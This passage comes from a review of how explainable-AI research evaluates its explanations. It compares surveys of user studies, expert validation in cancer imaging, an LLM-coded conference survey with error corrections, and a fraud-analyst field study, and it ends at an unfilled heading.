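Readers can check the survey's counts only in part. The annotated bibliography marks user studies with a "U", but the same mark appears on literature reviews and on papers labelled as not about counterfactuals, so adding up the marks will not reliably give 36.

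### Agents, robots and video games

The highest rate of user testing comes from a review of robots and software agents that explain their own behaviour. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers published between 2008 and 2018, selected from 303. It reports that 59% had a user study, 32% had no evaluation and 9% had an "empirical algorithmic evaluation", meaning one that used measures devised for the paper's own problem.

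The original wording settles the conflict between the two later reviews that cite these figures. Mangold and colleagues are right that 41% lacked an evaluation with users, since the 9% used computed measures instead. Naveed and colleagues report the numbers correctly, but they call the user studies "informal" and the other evaluations "thorough", which Anjomshoae and colleagues never did. Those labels make computed measures look like stronger evidence than user studies.

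Anjomshoae and colleagues have doubts about the user studies, which they say mostly used relatively simple scenarios. At least two reviewers graded each paper and rated the presentation of results as good in 12 of the 62 papers and poor in 27. The percentages need a little caution, because no whole number of papers out of 62 rounds to 59% or 9%. The team may have counted some papers twice or left some out.

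The inclusion rule probably explains much of the high rate. Anjomshoae and colleagues admitted a paper only if the robot or agent deliberately communicated an explanation, for example through text, images or coloured lights, and they excluded work on interpreting machine learning models. Co-workers are the obvious people to test in a paper on how a robot should tell them what it is about to do, but a paper on what a network's internal values represent may have no obvious test subjects.

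A review of a neighbouring field found much less testing with people. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed 520 search results to 25 papers, 15 of them from 2019. They report that 17 had no user testing, which leaves eight (32%) that did. But they name nine papers that tested with users, which would be 36%. The corpus is so small that a discrepancy of one paper changes the result by four percentage points.

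The papers that reported their number of participants had between three and 191. In one of the larger studies, 120 people watched an agent play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and predicted its next action. Explanations improved their understanding but made no significant difference to their trust. The three participants in the smallest study were deep learning experts who had helped develop the tool they were testing, so the result is little better than the authors' own opinion.

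Sixteen of the 25 papers used video games. Games are convenient for training an agent, but they seldom involve a professional whose work the explanation is supposed to support. Most of these papers could therefore do little more than test whether lay people can predict an agent's moves in a game such as *Pac-Man*. Developers are the main professionals who could use the explanations, because their job includes finding out why an agent plays badly.

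### Papers that use an existing method

A count of methods gives a method that nobody adopted the same weight as one that thousands of researchers use. Two of the most popular methods are LIME and SHAP. SHAP assigns each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Both have easy-to-use software libraries, and by May 2023 the papers that introduced them had more than 12,000 citations each. Other researchers' use of these methods may therefore be better evidence about the explanations people actually see than the original tests are.

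Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, asked how often authors call a model explainable without evaluating the explanations. They searched Scopus for application papers from 2016 to 2022 that referenced SHAP or LIME and got 487 results. They kept only open-access papers, which removed 201, and could not download another five. They then dropped 94 that were surveys, frameworks or tutorials, or that used no explanation method. Of the remaining 187, they classed 152 (81%) as having no evaluation.

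They counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study. The results differed greatly by type of paper.

| Explanation method in the paper | Papers | Evaluated | Share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method | 49 | 16 | 33% |
| The SHAP library | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| The LIME library | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| A combination of methods | 19 | 6 | 32% |
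| All | 187 | 35 | 19% |

More than a quarter of these "application papers" proposed a new explanation method. Of the remaining 138 papers, 19 evaluated the explanations, so excluding the papers with new methods raises the share with no evaluation from 81% to 86%. The higher figure better reflects how often researchers who use an existing method don't evaluate its explanations.

Even among the new-method papers, two thirds had no evaluation, whereas one third of the conference papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey offered only examples. Mainali and Weber's rule was, if anything, more lenient, so the gap probably comes from differences between the papers. The twelve conferences are selective and specialise in methods, while Scopus covers journals of every standard and subject.

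The exact percentages are less reliable. The first author reviewed all 281 full texts, and the paper reports no check by a second coder. Restricting the search to open-access papers removed 41% of the results, and nobody knows whether those papers evaluated their methods more or less often than the ones that remained. Mainali and Weber also do not say which parts of the records they searched, and 487 results is few for two such heavily cited methods.

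Mainali and Weber argue that every application needs its own evaluation, though this is debatable. Their reasons are that the quality of an explanation depends on the user, the subject and the task, and that the output of SHAP and LIME varies in quality. They cite work by Rafferty and colleagues in which human experts evaluated explanations from SHAP, LIME and RISE, and none of the three was helpful. Nobody could have predicted that from a good result for SHAP on loan applications.

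A team that used SHAP only to check whether its model relied on sensible features could object that it never promised to help anyone understand the model. Mainali and Weber partly meet this objection by including only papers that describe their model as explainable or interpretable, but one such description in any section was enough. The 152 papers therefore include some whose authors built their case on explainability and some whose authors used the word in passing. The criticism is much fairer to the first group.

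### Cancer imaging: many experts, few metrics

Medical papers also tend to apply existing methods, but many of their authors at least show the results to a doctor. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that used explanation methods with CT, MRI, ultrasound and other radiology images, and sorted them by how the researchers had validated the explanations.

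| Validation of the explanations | Studies | Share of all 371 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 48% |
| Experts or users | 104 | 28% |
| Mixed methods | 74 | 20% |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 | 3% |
| Clinical or other domain knowledge | 8 | 2% |

The last four rows add up to 196, although only 193 studies had any validation, because the categories overlap slightly. The percentages in the original table don't all have the same denominator. The table gives expert validation as 28% of all 371 studies, but mixed methods, in the next row, as 38.3% of the 193 validated ones. A quick reader would wrongly conclude that mixed methods were more common.

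The 74 studies in the mixed group make the contrast between experts and metrics less certain. Fotopoulos and colleagues write that these studies most often combined expert feedback with another kind of check. If all 74 involved experts, then 178 studies did in total, or 48%. If all 74 used metrics, then 84 studies did in total, or 23%, rather than only the ten classed under metrics.

However, few of those metrics may have measured the explanations. Fotopoulos and colleagues concede that most of them assess the predictions. One common metric was the area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates, say, malignant from benign tumours. In one example of mixed methods, a study combined a SHAP analysis with a radiologist's review. By that description, the SHAP analysis is the explanation itself, so the radiologist's review was the only evaluation of it.

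Validation also seemed to vary with the type of scan. Fotopoulos and colleagues report it for 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies, but only 45% of CT studies and 43% of MRI studies. None of their exact percentages corresponds to a whole number of studies in the final corpus. The percentages may predate the team's updated search, which added the 200 papers from 2024.

### Why the pattern reverses

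The table sets these results beside those of Nauta and colleagues. "No evaluation" includes papers with only examples.

| Corpus | Papers | Tested with people | No evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method papers at twelve conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | 312 | 22% | 33% |
| Counterfactual explanations (Keane and colleagues) | 117 | 31% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning (Wells and Bednarz) | 25 | 32% or 36% | Not reported |
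| Agents and robots (Anjomshoae and colleagues) | 62 | 59% | 32% |
| Applications that reference SHAP or LIME (Mainali and Weber) | 187 | Not reported | 81% |
| Cancer imaging (Fotopoulos and colleagues) | 371 | 28% to 48% | 48% |

The papers on agents and robots included user studies almost three times as often as the conference papers did, but about a third of each group had no evaluation. The two groups seem to differ more in how researchers test their explanations than in whether they test them. Cancer imaging studies, like the papers on agents and robots, tested explanations with people more often than with metrics, but more of them had no evaluation.

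None of these teams investigated why medical researchers prefer evaluation by experts while researchers at machine learning conferences prefer metrics. A likely reason is that each group uses the method that is easier for it. A machine learning group has computers and public image collections but may not know any radiologists. A hospital group often includes radiologists, who can look at some heatmaps in an afternoon, but it may never have done the kind of programming a deletion test requires.

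A paper's purpose probably also affects how it evaluates its method. Researchers who introduce a method have to persuade reviewers that it beats the existing ones, and a metric lets them rank the methods. Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to thyroid scans don't need to show that it beats other methods, and their readers are doctors who want to know whether the highlighted areas make clinical sense. Mainali and Weber's results fit this account, since authors who introduced a method evaluated it three times as often as authors who used the SHAP library.

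Coding rules may account for part of the contrast. In the much smaller mammography review described earlier, half of the 14 studies measured explanation quality on their own data, which does not fit well with the idea that medical researchers avoid metrics. A survey could test these explanations by also recording whether each paper has an author in a clinical department and whether it introduces a method. If a paper's purpose matters more than access to doctors, hospital teams with a new method should report metrics about as often as computer scientists do.

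### An expert's approval is not a real-task test

Most of the expert validation in cancer imaging consisted of asking doctors whether the explanations agreed with their own reasoning. For example, a model might classify thyroid nodules on ultrasound as benign or malignant, and a radiologist might confirm that 95 of 100 heatmaps highlight the nodule. The radiologist could already see the nodule, and the difficult part is deciding whether it is malignant. A heatmap centred on the nodule can look equally sensible whether the model gets that decision right or wrong.

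In a real-task test, the radiologist would decide which patients need a biopsy, with and without the heatmap, and researchers would compare the decisions with the confirmed diagnoses. The radiologist might approve of every heatmap but make the same decisions as without them, or worse ones.

In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues searched five databases for studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals had evaluated explanations, and kept 42. In 18 of these, participants did something like their own work, making a decision about a patient's case with the system's help. In the other 24, they did only a proxy task, such as rating the quality of the explanation.

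That share is not a reliable guide to the cancer imaging studies. Babakov and colleagues found only 42 suitable papers in all of medicine, while Fotopoulos and colleagues found at least 104 in cancer imaging alone. The extra year explains some of the difference, since more than half of the cancer imaging corpus dates from 2024. The selection rules also differed. Babakov and colleagues searched for abstracts that mentioned both users or experts and some form of evaluation, whereas Fotopoulos and colleagues read full texts and counted feedback even when it was not labelled as validation. The extra cancer imaging papers probably include many brief checks, which are less likely to involve a real decision about a patient.

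Few of the papers Babakov and colleagues reviewed isolated the effect of the explanation, either. Fourteen compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using the system, but of the 41 papers they classified by aim, only two compared AI with and without an explanation.

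## Counting again for 2023 to 2025, and comparing the years

The corpus that Nauta and colleagues collected ends in 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted again for 2023 to 2025 and found user studies in 11% of XAI papers at three leading conferences, half the earlier 22%. The two teams chose different papers and read them in different ways, and neither found a decline within its own years, so the two figures don't establish that user testing halved.

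### 617 papers and 20 questions

Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their survey to support their argument that XAI researchers keep inventing methods before anyone has settled what an explanation should achieve or how to test it. They collected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR whose abstracts contain "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to select the papers that mainly claimed to study the explainability of machine learning models. That left 617 papers, and they used the same model to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each.

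The text gives the years as 2023 and 2024, but the results also cover ICLR 2025. Each conference appears twice, in consecutive years. The table shows the average, lowest and highest values across these six meetings.

| What the paper claims | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| A concrete downstream impact | 76% | 70% | 84% |
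| A comparison with existing methods | 74% | 69% | 82% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% | 49% | 63% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| A formal definition of explainability | 11% | 7% | 16% |
| A user study | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| A simulated user study | 4% | 2% | 6% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues take the small differences between conferences as a sign that the results are stable. For user studies, the differences are suspiciously small. The published fractions fit 66 user studies in 614 papers, including four in the 38 papers from ICML 2023. Even if the true rate were the same at every conference, the rates in samples of these sizes would typically vary by about three percentage points. The published rates vary by about one point, so some of their similarity is luck.

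The team also applied the procedure to two more specialised conferences, CVPR 2025 (computer vision) and ACL 2025 (language processing). The user-study rates were 19% and 20%, almost twice the rate in the main survey. The text reports 79 relevant papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but the published fractions fit only totals of 26 and 56, which would mean five user studies at CVPR and 11 at ACL. With five out of 26, the true rate at CVPR could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. On those counts, the two conferences together have 16 user studies in 82 papers, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap from the main survey.

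### What a "yes" means

Moshkovitz and colleagues recorded only what each paper claims, because they did not trust a language model to judge whether the claims were sound. This restriction matters more for some questions than for others.

Authors who say they ran a user study almost certainly did, so the claim is reasonable evidence that a study took place, but not that it was done well.

A claim to have tested faithfulness is less reliable, because some authors base it on fidelity scores, which Nauta and colleagues coded as output-completeness. The 56% therefore can't be compared with the earlier counts of papers that measured correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues call faithfulness tests "by far the most common" kind of evaluation, but none of their 20 questions covers plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues found was among the qualities measured most often. The questions also don't cover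 whether a paper offered only examples as evidence, so the survey can't update the finding that a third of method papers did.

The 76% for downstream impact can be far higher than the 11% for user studies because "any concrete downstream impact" shown through experiments qualifies. The question's examples are debugging a model, improving its performance and finding spurious correlations, all of which a researcher can do without recruiting anybody. Even if every paper with a real or simulated user study also claimed an impact, more than 60% of all the papers would have claimed one with neither kind of study. Some of those claims need no users, since a test set is enough to show that a method makes a model more accurate, but the 76% is not evidence that explanations helped people do their work.

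The surveyed papers are also an imperfect match for the argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize *post-hoc* methods, which explain a model after training, and treat models that are interpretable by design as a separate subject. Yet half of the surveyed papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations. These two shares may also describe a different set of papers from the survey's other results. For NeurIPS 2023, the fractions for these two questions fit a total of 151 papers, while those for the other questions fit about 114, which suggests that the two shares come from an earlier stage of the filtering.

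### Correcting for the coder's mistakes

The language model gave the same answer as the team on 22 of the 25 questions the team checked (88%). Because the team checked so few of the more than 12,000 answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 96%. The team does not report checking the model's decisions about which papers belonged in the survey.

A single agreement rate is also the wrong tool for correcting a count, because the two possible mistakes have opposite effects. *Sensitivity* is the share of papers with a user study that the coder marks "yes", and *specificity* is the share of papers without one that the coder marks "no". Low sensitivity makes the count too low, and low specificity makes it too high. Together they determine what the survey reports:

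observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed rate was 10.6%. If the model's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 95%, which would be respectable for any coder, the true rate would be (0.106 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.6%. In 1,000 papers, 66 would have a user study, and the model would find 59 of them. It would also wrongly mark 47 of the other 934, so 44% of the 106 papers it counted would be mistakes.

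| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the survey reports 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 97% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 99% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 19.6% |

Specificity matters so much because papers without a user study greatly outnumber papers with one. The same error rates distort the share of a common category much less. For example, correcting the 56% counted for faithfulness tests, assuming 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, gives 60%.

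The results rule out some of the worst cases. If the specificity for user studies were only 88%, the model would mark 12% of papers "yes" even if none of them had a user study. It marked fewer, so the specificity must be at least about 89%. By the same reasoning, it must be at least 96% for simulated user studies, which the model reported in only 4% of papers. The specificity for real user studies may be just as high, but nobody has checked.

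Two people could check the model's labels by reading all 66 papers marked "yes" and a random 200 of the roughly 548 marked "no". That is 266 papers, fewer than the 312 that Nauta and colleagues coded by hand. Suppose that 56 of the 66 really had a user study, and that two of the 200 had one the model missed. At that rate, the model would have missed about five or six papers among the 548, so the corrected total would be about 61 or 62, or 10% of the corpus. Allowing for sampling error in the 200, the range would be about 9% to 12%. Anyone repeating the survey with a newer language model could test it on the same 266 papers.

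### What the older figures measured

The earliest long series comes from *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), which reviews explanations in systems that give advice, from the medical expert systems of the 1980s to film and product recommenders. Nunes and Jannach searched four publishers' databases in August 2016 and narrowed 1,209 papers to 217. Of these, 101 proposed a technique for generating explanations and 89 described a tool that included them. The rest evaluated explanations or discussed their foundations.

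Of the 190 papers with a technique or a tool, 40 (21%) evaluated the explanations beyond a toy example. The share rose from zero in the 1980s to 36% after 2010. This is one of the few trends in the literature that span decades and come from one team using one set of rules. The trend is less simple when techniques and tools are counted separately. The table gives the number of papers with an evaluation, with totals calculated from the published percentages.

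| Period | Techniques | Tools | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 17 | 0% |
| 1990s | 5 of 23 (22%) | 3 of 39 (8%) | 13% |
| 2000s | 11 of 22 (50%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 30% |
| 2010 to August 2016 | 19 of 41 (46%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 36% |

Papers on techniques included evaluations more often in the 2000s than before. After that, the rates for techniques and tools both stayed about the same. The combined share still rose from 30% to 36% because papers on techniques, which included evaluations far more often than papers on tools, grew from 22 of 40 papers to 41 of 56. With the 2000s mix of techniques and tools, the share after 2010 would have been about 28%.

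Nauta and colleagues compare the review's 21% with their own 58%. They give the review's years as 1990 to 2017, but it includes the 1980s and its search ended in 2016. A fairer comparison would use only the review's most recent period and only papers that introduce a technique, because those are closest to the method papers of 2014 to 2020. On that basis, the earlier figure is 46%. Of the later papers, 67% went beyond examples, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 37.

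Even in this comparison, the two surveys differ in what they counted and where they looked. Nunes and Jannach counted three studies that only measured computing speed, which Nauta and colleagues would not accept as evaluation. Nunes and Jannach also excluded explanations meant for data scientists, and their databases cover all of computer science, while the later survey covers twelve selective conferences. Some of the 21 points may be progress, but we can't tell how many from these two surveys.

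In the same review, user studies made up 52% of the evaluations of techniques and tools, a figure that later papers rarely cite. That is about 22 studies, or about 12% of the 190 papers. Another 22 papers in the corpus were about evaluating explanations, and all of them reported user studies. Including those papers and the five on foundations would raise the share to at least 20%, so the inclusion rule alone changes the result by at least eight points.

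The 5% from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a broad survey of XAI, is the hardest figure in the series to compare with the others. According to Nauta and colleagues, it includes only papers that quantified the relevance of their method. That is a narrower test than "anything beyond a toy example", so the drop from 21% to 5% and the later rise to 58% don't show that evaluation became less or more common.

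### Why 22% and 11% do not show a halving

Setting the user-study figures side by side gives a misleadingly tidy curve.

| Survey | Years covered | Papers | With a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunes and Jannach | 1980s to 2016 | 190 | about 12% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 2014 to 2020 | 312 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 617 | 11% |

Chance can't explain the last step, between 22% and 11%. With samples this large, repeat surveys using the same methods would usually find a gap of 6 to 17 points. The gap must come from either a real change or a difference in what the teams did, and they did several things differently.

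**Conferences.** Nauta and colleagues covered twelve conferences, and Moshkovitz and colleagues covered only three of them, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In the earlier survey, the share of papers with a user study ranged from 6% at one conference to 36% at another. The checks on CVPR and ACL, which were also among the twelve, suggest that the choice of conferences matters too. In 2025 the same language model, given the same questions, found user studies there almost twice as often as in the main survey. If NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supplied 40% of the earlier papers and already had a rate of 11%, the other nine conferences would have needed a rate of 29% to bring the total to 22%. That rate is high but within the range that Nauta and colleagues found.

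The direct solution would be to compute the earlier rate for those three conferences alone. The public database can't supply it, because Qazi and colleagues list no field for evaluation. Somebody would have to export the list of papers from those conferences and read them again. The website's code allows new fields, so the results could be added to the same database.

The 22% is a share of papers that introduce a method, while the 11% is a share of all 614 XAI papers in the sample. This difference can account for only a small part of the gap. About 476 of the 614 had a new method as their main contribution. Even if all 66 user studies were in those papers, the rate among them would be only 14%.

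The keywords also differ. The earlier title search covered "explanation", but Moshkovitz and colleagues' four words do not include it. Their first filter would exclude a paper whose abstract mentions "better explanations for loan applicants" unless it also used a word such as "explainable". Such papers may well include user tests more often than papers on "interpretable representations", although neither survey measured this.

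In the later corpus, 19% of papers are mainly about *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a network. Another 31% study concepts inside models, though the two groups overlap. Many of the concept papers use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to name. Most readers of this work are other researchers, so a user study would often have no obvious purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they don't mean to criticise research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding, but they still include it in the denominator.

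If none of the mechanistic papers had a user study, removing them would raise the rate to about 14%. Also restricting the count to papers with a new method could raise it to at most 19%, and only if every mechanistic paper introduced a method and every user study was in the remaining papers. The real effect must be much smaller.

People read the earlier papers and a language model read the later ones. If the true rate in 2023 to 2025 was 22%, the model must have missed more than half of the user studies, even if it never wrongly reported one. That seems unlikely, since a user study is usually easy to spot, but the check on 25 answers can't rule it out. False positives would make the true gap larger. The true gap might also be larger because Nauta and colleagues skipped the appendices, while Moshkovitz and colleagues do not say whether their model read them.

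Together, these differences could easily explain the whole gap. The choice of conferences is the most likely cause, because both surveys show how much it matters. But a real decline is still possible, particularly if researchers who publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have moved towards topics that call for fewer user studies.

### Trends that appear within a single survey

A trend found by one team applying the same rules to every year is more trustworthy than one that appears only when readers combine two surveys. The table sorts the apparent trends into these two kinds.

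| Apparent trend | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Authors of explanation techniques evaluated more often in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s | Within Nunes and Jannach |
| Fewer method papers relied on examples alone between 2016 and 2020 | Within Nauta and colleagues |
| The share with user studies stayed at about 20% between 2016 and 2020 | Within Nauta and colleagues |
| The share with user studies stayed at about 11% between 2023 and 2025 | Within Moshkovitz and colleagues |
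| Mechanistic interpretability grew between 2023 and 2025 | Within Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| Evaluation rose from 5% or 21% of papers to 58% | Only between surveys |
| User studies fell from 22% of papers to 11% | Only between surveys |

The user-study rate is flat within each of the two later surveys but about half as high in the second, which used different conferences, different keywords and a different coder. If the rate really halved, it must have done so almost entirely in 2021 and 2022, which neither survey covers, and then stopped falling. The change in measuring method is a simpler explanation.

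The flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 is only weak evidence that the share is stable, however. Over a single year, the share of papers with a user study went from 11.4% to 11.1% at NeurIPS, from 10.5% to 8.6% at ICML, and from 10.9% to 11.0% at ICLR. Across the three conferences, there were 27 user studies in 244 papers in the first year and 39 in 370 in the second, which is compatible with a rise or fall of up to about five points. A steady decline of one or two points a year would be too small to detect.

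The growth of mechanistic interpretability is clearer. Its share of papers rose at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. If these papers seldom include user studies, their growth will lower the overall rate of user studies even if other papers include them as often as before. A survey that tracks this rate over time therefore needs to report it separately for papers that promise to help a particular group of users.

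## Why evaluation on real tasks stays rare

The counts show how rarely researchers test explanations on real tasks, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes: such tests are expensive, conferences reward new methods, researchers design explanations for people like themselves, and weak evaluation has become a habit. Some also argue that testing without users is often the right choice.

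### What a realistic test requires

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a test on a real task needs four things: the actual task with the job's own measure of success, data from that job, the people who do it, and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation. They think every existing study lacks at least one of these. For example, Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthesiologists assess the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, but compared doctors who saw a prediction and an explanation with doctors who saw neither.

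To meet all four conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with a large online retailer. Its software scores each transaction for the risk of fraud, approves those with low scores, declines those with high scores, and sends most of the rest to human analysts. The researchers had 231,362 past transactions, the model the retailer was using, and all three analysts available for the job. They tested whether the analysts made better decisions when they saw the six features that had most influenced the score.

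They also had to work out what each mistake costs the retailer. Blocking a genuine order can lose the sale and the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs the goods, the refund and card fees, and can attract more fraud. With the values they chose, partly by consulting the analysts, the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes is

regret = (0.8 × value of genuine orders blocked + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

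The 4 includes the customer's expected future purchases. Blocking a genuine $100 order therefore costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Accuracy would weight the two mistakes equally. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the actual analysts were in any condition.

Jesus and colleagues had run a simpler version in 2021 with the same retailer and the same three analysts.

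| | Earlier study (2021) | Later study (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50%, set by the researchers | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Measure of good decisions | Accuracy and related scores | Regret, with accuracy for comparison |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
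| Result for explanations | Higher accuracy | No improvement found |

In the later study, regret was 8.9% with the fraud score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three explanation methods, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per transaction. Yet the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of rose by more than ten percentage points, so the explanations would have looked successful in a satisfaction survey.

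The new measure doesn't explain the different conclusion, since explanations didn't improve accuracy either. The cause could be the realistic share of fraud, the extra option, the larger sample or chance, but the researchers changed too many things at once to tell which. The choice of measure did affect how useful the fraud score itself appeared. Seeing the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% but hardly changed regret, because the analysts blocked fewer genuine orders without catching more fraud.

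Three analysts are also too few to show how others would react. All three saw the score alone before they saw the explanations, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

### Cost explains missing experts better than missing users

The analysts reviewed 3,500 transactions across the seven conditions. At the published average times, this took at most 61 hours, or about 20 hours each. The bigger obstacle for most research groups is finding a company willing to share its data, its model and its staff.

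Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of experts, although there is little direct evidence for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite cost only "anecdotally" as a reason machine learning researchers avoid user studies.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the shortage of studies with lay people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid 200 online participants £3 each, £600 in total, for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Many research groups could afford that, yet 78% of the method papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey had no user study.

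Studies with people take work beyond paying the participants. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photos of animals. The master's student who ran it first needed a pilot study to find animals that people could easily recognise, and then had to redraw the heatmaps in a single style because the different formats confused people. A deletion test needs none of this, so it remains the easier choice even when participants are cheap.

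Cost also doesn't explain why studies so rarely use developers as test subjects. Machine learning researchers can reach developers more easily than any other experts, yet Mangold and colleagues found no user study aimed at them.

### Do conferences discourage applied work?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame how research is rewarded. They argue that a paper can get accepted for a new method alone, without showing that it is useful, while people may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". An author who spends a year arranging a hospital trial would then get little credit for it. Orgad and colleagues add that most machine learning methods have to beat their rivals on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability has no agreed standard of success.

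This is plausible, but Orgad and colleagues assert it without comparing acceptance rates or reviewers' scores. Their closest figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submissions as insufficiently actionable. This figure describes the workshop's submissions and doesn't measure how reviewers elsewhere treat applied work. Orgad and colleagues list it under methodological limitations rather than incentives. If anything, it shows that some reviewers object to missing applications when a venue asks for them.

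The share of published papers that introduce new methods doesn't show whether reviewers prefer such papers either. About 77% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had a new method as their main contribution, but all of them had been accepted. If the share was the same among rejected papers, reviewers showed no preference.

Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls a 2023 NeurIPS workshop that he and others organised to give applied work more visibility. Few applied papers arrived, which shows that inviting them doesn't produce them quickly. The anecdote also suggests that rewards at a single venue are not enough, but it is compatible with the incentive argument, because a workshop paper brings much less prestige than a main conference paper and nobody can arrange a field trial between a call for papers and its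 deadline.

"Actionable" is also broader than "tested with users". Orgad and colleagues count a method as actionable if, for example, it lets developers edit a model's behaviour, and developers can verify such an edit without recruiting study participants. Conferences could therefore reward actionable work and still publish few tests with doctors or fraud analysts.

### Designing for oneself, and relying on habit

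Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) suggest a different cause in *Explainable AI*. They argue that most AI researchers design explanations for themselves instead of their users, and should draw more on the social and behavioural sciences. They borrow the idea from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames poor software on programmers who design for themselves.

They rely on a "light scan" of the 23 workshop papers mentioned earlier. A sample this small from 2017 is weak evidence about current practice, and a scan can't show whom the authors had in mind unless they say so.

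Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods on a project, 24 of them academics, and asked whom the explanations were for. Respondents could give more than one answer: 21 named machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 named experts in other fields, and 10 named non-experts. Designing for people like oneself was therefore common, but it was often deliberate. This is not a mistake if developers are the real users, but it makes the lack of tests with developers harder to excuse.

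The survey is also the best available evidence of people's habits in choosing methods and checking explanations. Eighteen respondents chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented and 16 because it was popular, but only 10 because rigorous research supported it. The table shows how they checked whether their explanations were correct.

| Check | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
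| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 |
| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 3 |

A user study is a poor way to find out whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so the low count of four is less worrying than the first row. The most common check, shown in that row, was agreement with experts, which measures plausibility. Another five respondents accepted explanations simply because they matched expectations.

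Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Those 26 may be right, but the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions.

The published answers don't show why so few people ran user studies. None of the listed difficulties concerns recruiting participants or persuading reviewers, so we can't tell from the survey whether habit, cost or rewards matter most. Srinivas says the survey was meant to examine whether useful applications exist but stay hidden inside companies. It is a weak test of that, because only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry.

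### The case for testing without users

Satisfaction ratings can mislead because people may prefer explanations that are simple or that confirm what they already believe. A researcher who selects methods by popularity could then end up with explanations that are pleasant but wrong. This is a poor objection to measuring performance, because radiologists' diagnoses can still show that a heatmap they like is misleading, provided the test includes enough cases in which the model is wrong. People's preferences are also not so predictable, since the participants in Förster and colleagues' work did not favour the simplest explanations.

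A second argument is that new methods aren't ready for trials. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it with people. Testing an explanation that doesn't reflect the model would be wasteful and, in a hospital, could be dangerous. This justifies leaving a user study out of the first paper on a method, but not out of every later one. SHAP is a mature method, yet Mainali and Weber found that researchers who use it seldom evaluate its explanations.

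Some research has no users to test because it aims to understand how models work. Orgad and colleagues discuss David Bau's defence of such curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody can predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. In support, they cite a study of how language models store information, which proposed no application but inspired later methods for editing what a model knows. They accept that exploratory work is necessary. Researchers who study a network out of curiosity don't need to test their work with users, but they should if they claim that it helps a particular group of users.

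### Do people understand more correct explanations better?

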